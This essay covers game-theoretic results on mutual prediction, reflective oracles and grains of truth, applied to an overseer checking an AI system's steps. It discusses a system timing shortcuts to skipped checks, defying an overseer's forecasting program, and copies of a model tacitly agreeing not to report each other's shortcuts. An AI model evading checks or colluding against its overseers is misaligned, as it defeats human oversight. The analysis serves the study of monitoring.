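The main objection to the theorem is that the grain-of-truth condition is very hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which it holds. Two players play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each considers only policies that cooperate until some round, or forever, and switch permanently to defection if the other defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives these policies, its best response is also a policy of this type. Both players therefore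 have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Adding tit for tat to the set breaks this property, because a player's best response may then lie outside the set.

### Why the best response keeps leaving the set

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding a missing policy doesn't solve the problem. If agent 1's best response is not among the policies that agent 2 considers, agent 2 can add it. But this changes agent 2's beliefs and may change its own best response, which agent 1 may then have to add, so each addition can leave another policy missing. A solution needs a set of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

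John Nachbar showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), and more generally in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), that this difficulty extends to a large class of repeated games. In these games, three properties can't all hold: players learn to predict each other whenever both follow policies that the other considers possible; the sets of policies they consider possible are varied enough; and each player's best response is in the set that the other considers.

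The checking game illustrates the argument, assuming for now that the overseer sees every step. For any plan without randomness that the system thinks the overseer might follow, a varied set of system policies includes one that takes a shortcut at exactly the steps where the plan skips a check. If the overseer follows the plan against this policy, it eventually learns to predict the system and can see that it is checking the compliant steps and missing the shortcuts. Reversing its choices would raise its payoff from −1 to 0 at the compliant steps and from −5 to −1 at the shortcuts. Therefore, no such plan is a best response to the overseer's own beliefs.

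The result depends on the variety of the policies. Critics can object that a grain of truth only requires a player to consider the policy it actually faces, not one that defeats each of its own plans. The theorem doesn't apply to the small prisoner's dilemma example because its set of policies is so narrow. But an overseer who meets an unfamiliar system has no good reason to choose such a narrow set.

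Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They studied matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They shifted the payoffs by small random amounts at the start and told each player only their own. For almost all such payoffs, perfectly rational players fail to learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. Some of the time, the probability a player assigns to the other's action differs substantially from the true one.

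The checking game shows why exact mutual prediction fails in a simplified case where both sides care only about the current step. A perfectly rational system randomises only if it expects a check with a probability exactly equal to its threshold, which almost never happens when payoffs are randomly shifted. Suppose the overseer predicts a shortcut with a probability of 20%. Because the system doesn't randomise, the true probability is 0% or 100%, so the prediction is off by 20 or 80 points. Predicting 0% or 100% can't make both sides accurate either, because their fixed actions would then have to form an equilibrium, and the checking game has no equilibrium in fixed actions.

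This result relies on perfect rationality as well as uncertainty about payoffs. A system that expects a check with 24.9% probability gains only 0.004 on average from a shortcut. If it ignored such small differences, it could take the shortcut 20% of the time and lose almost nothing, and the overseer's prediction of 20% would be correct. Foster and Young also consider players who learn only from each other's actions, but an overseer who can read a system's reasoning or run a copy of it has other evidence.

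### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from an even simpler obstacle. Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and each has the other's source code and unlimited computing power. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes. They can't both predict correctly by some other means either, because if the player who wants different coins could predict "heads", it would choose tails, but the other player, who wants them to match, could predict this and choose tails as well.

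Their solution gives both programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer in general. A program asks it about a machine M and a probability p: does M output 1 with a probability greater than p? M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
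- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

A machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with a probability above one-half, and then do the opposite. The oracle can't always answer yes, because the machine would then always output 0, and it can't always answer no, because the machine would then always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time. That probability equals the threshold in the question, and only then may the oracle answer at random. No other answer rate is consistent. If the oracle answered yes 30% of the time, for example, the machine would output 1 with a probability of 70%, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time.

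The same idea applies to the checking game. The system asks the oracle whether the overseer checks with a probability above 25%, and takes the shortcut if the answer is no. The overseer asks whether the system takes the shortcut with a probability above 20%, and checks if the answer is yes. The only consistent oracle answers yes to the system 80% of the time and yes to the overseer 25% of the time. So the system takes the shortcut 20% of the time and the overseer checks 25% of the time, which is the mixed equilibrium from earlier. Each knows the correct probabilities but not what the other will do at a particular step.

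Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play. Both agents must use the same oracle, because with different oracles they could follow different equilibria and fail to coordinate.

### From the oracle to a grain of truth

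These agents choose only once and don't have to learn about each other. Leike and colleagues extend the idea to agents that learn over an unlimited number of steps, and obtain a grain of truth as follows:

1. List every program that can use random numbers and consult the oracle. Each describes a possible environment, including any other agents in it.
2. Some of these programs never produce an answer. The oracle fills the gap by assigning the missing probability, so every program on the list gives a complete set of predictions.
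3. Give each program a positive initial probability, for example a higher one if it is shorter. The agent's predictions are a weighted average over the list. A program with access to the oracle can compute this average, so the average is on the list too.
4. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle which is worth more. If they are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random. A program can therefore carry out the agent's best response.
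5. An environment that contains another agent of this kind is therefore on the list as well, and the first agent gives it a positive probability.

The set already contains the best responses, which closes the loop described by Meulemans and colleagues. Nachbar's argument doesn't apply because the set may not contain deterministic versions of those best responses. Such versions exist, but a program with the oracle typically can't compute them because it can't detect with certainty when two actions are exactly tied.

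A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which the agents don't know the rules or even that there is another player. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so the player who wants the coins to match wins two-thirds of the time. Either player could win every time by changing its policy, but each begins almost certain that any deviation would leave it with no reward from then on. Since neither deviates, neither finds out that it is wrong. Both eventually predict correctly what they will see, but they never reach an equilibrium.

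Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes it try actions that its prior beliefs would otherwise rule out. If all agents do this, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response approaches 100% in any game that a program can simulate. The proofs are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An overseer might hesitate to let a system explore in this way, because some experiments can do lasting damage.

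In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which players know the game and don't deliberately explore. They write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution for it. In their proof, they construct one broad prediction rule that gives at least a fixed share of probability to every policy in the set. Players who expect others to follow this rule, and who respond optimally, converge to approximate equilibrium. They don't need to know that the others reason the same way, which corrects a claim in the 2016 paper. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracle to any finite number of actions.

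This result is compatible with Foster and Young's, even though the players in both are perfectly rational and know only their own payoffs. Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range, and their result covers almost all of them. Wyeth and colleagues assume payoffs that a program can compute, which can be exceptions because almost no number in a continuous range is computable. The agents of Wyeth and colleagues also share an oracle, and the proof gives no reason to expect that two separately built agents would share one.

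### Agents that predict their own actions

In the work described so far, an agent predicts its surroundings and then chooses its action separately. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a *universe*, which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. As it acts, the agent learns about itself as well as the other agents.

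This matters when agents resemble each other. Suppose two copies of an AI model play a prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 5 for defecting alone, and that cooperating alone pays 0. One copy considers two universes equally likely. In one of them both copies cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other both cooperate 10% of the time. In this invented example, its own choice is evidence about which universe it is in:

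| | Chance that the other cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| If it cooperates | 82% | 2.46 |
| If it defects | 18% | 1.72 |

It therefore cooperates. An agent that treated its own choice as independent of the other's would put the chance that the other cooperates at 50%, whatever it chose itself. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

Philosophers disagree about which agent is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues favour the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict. But in this example, the agent's choice is evidence about the other copy's only while the agent is uncertain about the universe.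 Once it was sure that both copies cooperate 90% of the time, it would learn nothing more from its own choice, and defecting would have the higher expected payoff (4.6 against 2.7). For cooperation to last, the agent's choice would have to remain evidence about the other copy's even after the agent had learned about the universe.

Two new equilibrium concepts allow for connections between an agent's actions and those of others. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including possibly wrong ones about how its actions relate to those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are best responses given the actual similarities between the agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium and, under further conditions, towards an embedded equilibrium.

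The paper supplies the grain of truth by constructing a Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. It is a prediction rule that covers every universe a program can simulate, as well as universes in which other agents use the same rule. Two agents that use it can predict each other consistently without a highest level of mutual prediction, which the paper calls infinite-order theory of mind. The rule gives simpler universes a higher initial probability. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents expect some similarity from the start.

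That could matter for oversight if a developer used one copy of a model to check another. Each copy might predict the other well by considering what it would do itself. But their cooperation need not help the developer, because in the checking game, two copies that valued each other's success could tacitly agree not to report shortcuts.

### What a real program can do

A reflective oracle isn't computable, which means that no program can answer every question put to it to a guaranteed accuracy. However, Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is *limit-computable*. A program can keep revising its answers so that they come arbitrarily close to the oracle's, but nobody can tell in general how close the current answers are. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to their more general version of the oracle.

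The method searches for consistent answers to a growing list of questions. At stage k, it considers k questions, allows 2ᵏ + 1 possible answer rates for each, and runs every machine in the questions for k steps. It keeps a set of answers only if they pass this limited test, and backtracks if it later reaches a dead end. Stage 5 has about 39 million possible sets of answers, and stage 10 has about 10³⁰. The search doesn't visit them all, but this growth helps explain why the method works as a proof but isn't practical to run.

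The convergence results also concern endless play, so none of them shows that two agents will predict each other well within a thirty-step task. Meulemans and colleagues argue that their agents are a useful model of current AI systems because the models underlying those systems also predict both their own actions and their observations. But this similarity doesn't show that a language model assigns any probability to its overseer's actual behavior.

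An ordinary forecasting program has another weakness that agents with a shared oracle avoid. The system may be able to run the program and do the opposite of what it predicts. This works if, for example, the program uses no randomness and takes the overseer one minute to run, and the system has a copy of it, the same inputs and two minutes. If the forecast is a probability, the system can choose whichever action the program rates less likely, so the program never gives more than 50% to what happens. However, the overseer can predict the system's actions exactly if it has enough time to run the system and the system can't anticipate the result.

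### Predicting actions, probabilities and bounds

An overseer might want to predict that step 12 will be a shortcut, that it has a 20% chance of being one, or that the total loss will stay below some limit. The impossibility results affect these predictions differently.

Two agents can't both predict each other's exact actions in games like matching pennies and the checking game, where one of them always gains by defying the other's prediction. Reflective oracles don't change this, because they give each agent only the probabilities of the other's actions. But exact mutual prediction is possible in many other games. In the altered checking game, where the overseer gains from every check, the AI can correctly predict a check and the overseer can correctly predict compliance.

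Whether two agents can predict each other's probabilities is harder to judge. The oracle results prove that two idealised agents can do so correctly, even in matching pennies. Foster and Young rule this out for perfectly rational players who learn only from actions, in certain games and for almost all payoffs. Nachbar's theorem removes a general reason to expect success, because a varied set of hypotheses may leave out what the other side actually does, but it doesn't show that a particular pair of agents will predict badly. An overseer can still estimate probabilities from evidence, but it can't assume that its estimates will remain accurate once the system responds to them.

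These results still allow a bound that holds whatever the system does. If the overseer checks every step, it loses exactly 1 per step, as shown earlier. Random checks give a weaker bound for less effort. If the overseer checks each step with probability 26% and every check of a shortcut reveals it, the chance that a system gets through its first 15 shortcuts unnoticed is 0.74¹⁵, or about 1.1%. This holds for a system at any level, even one with a complete copy of the overseer's program, as long as it can't see the random draws in advance. If checks reveal only half of the shortcuts, the chance rises to about 12%, so the overseer has to know how reliable its checks are.
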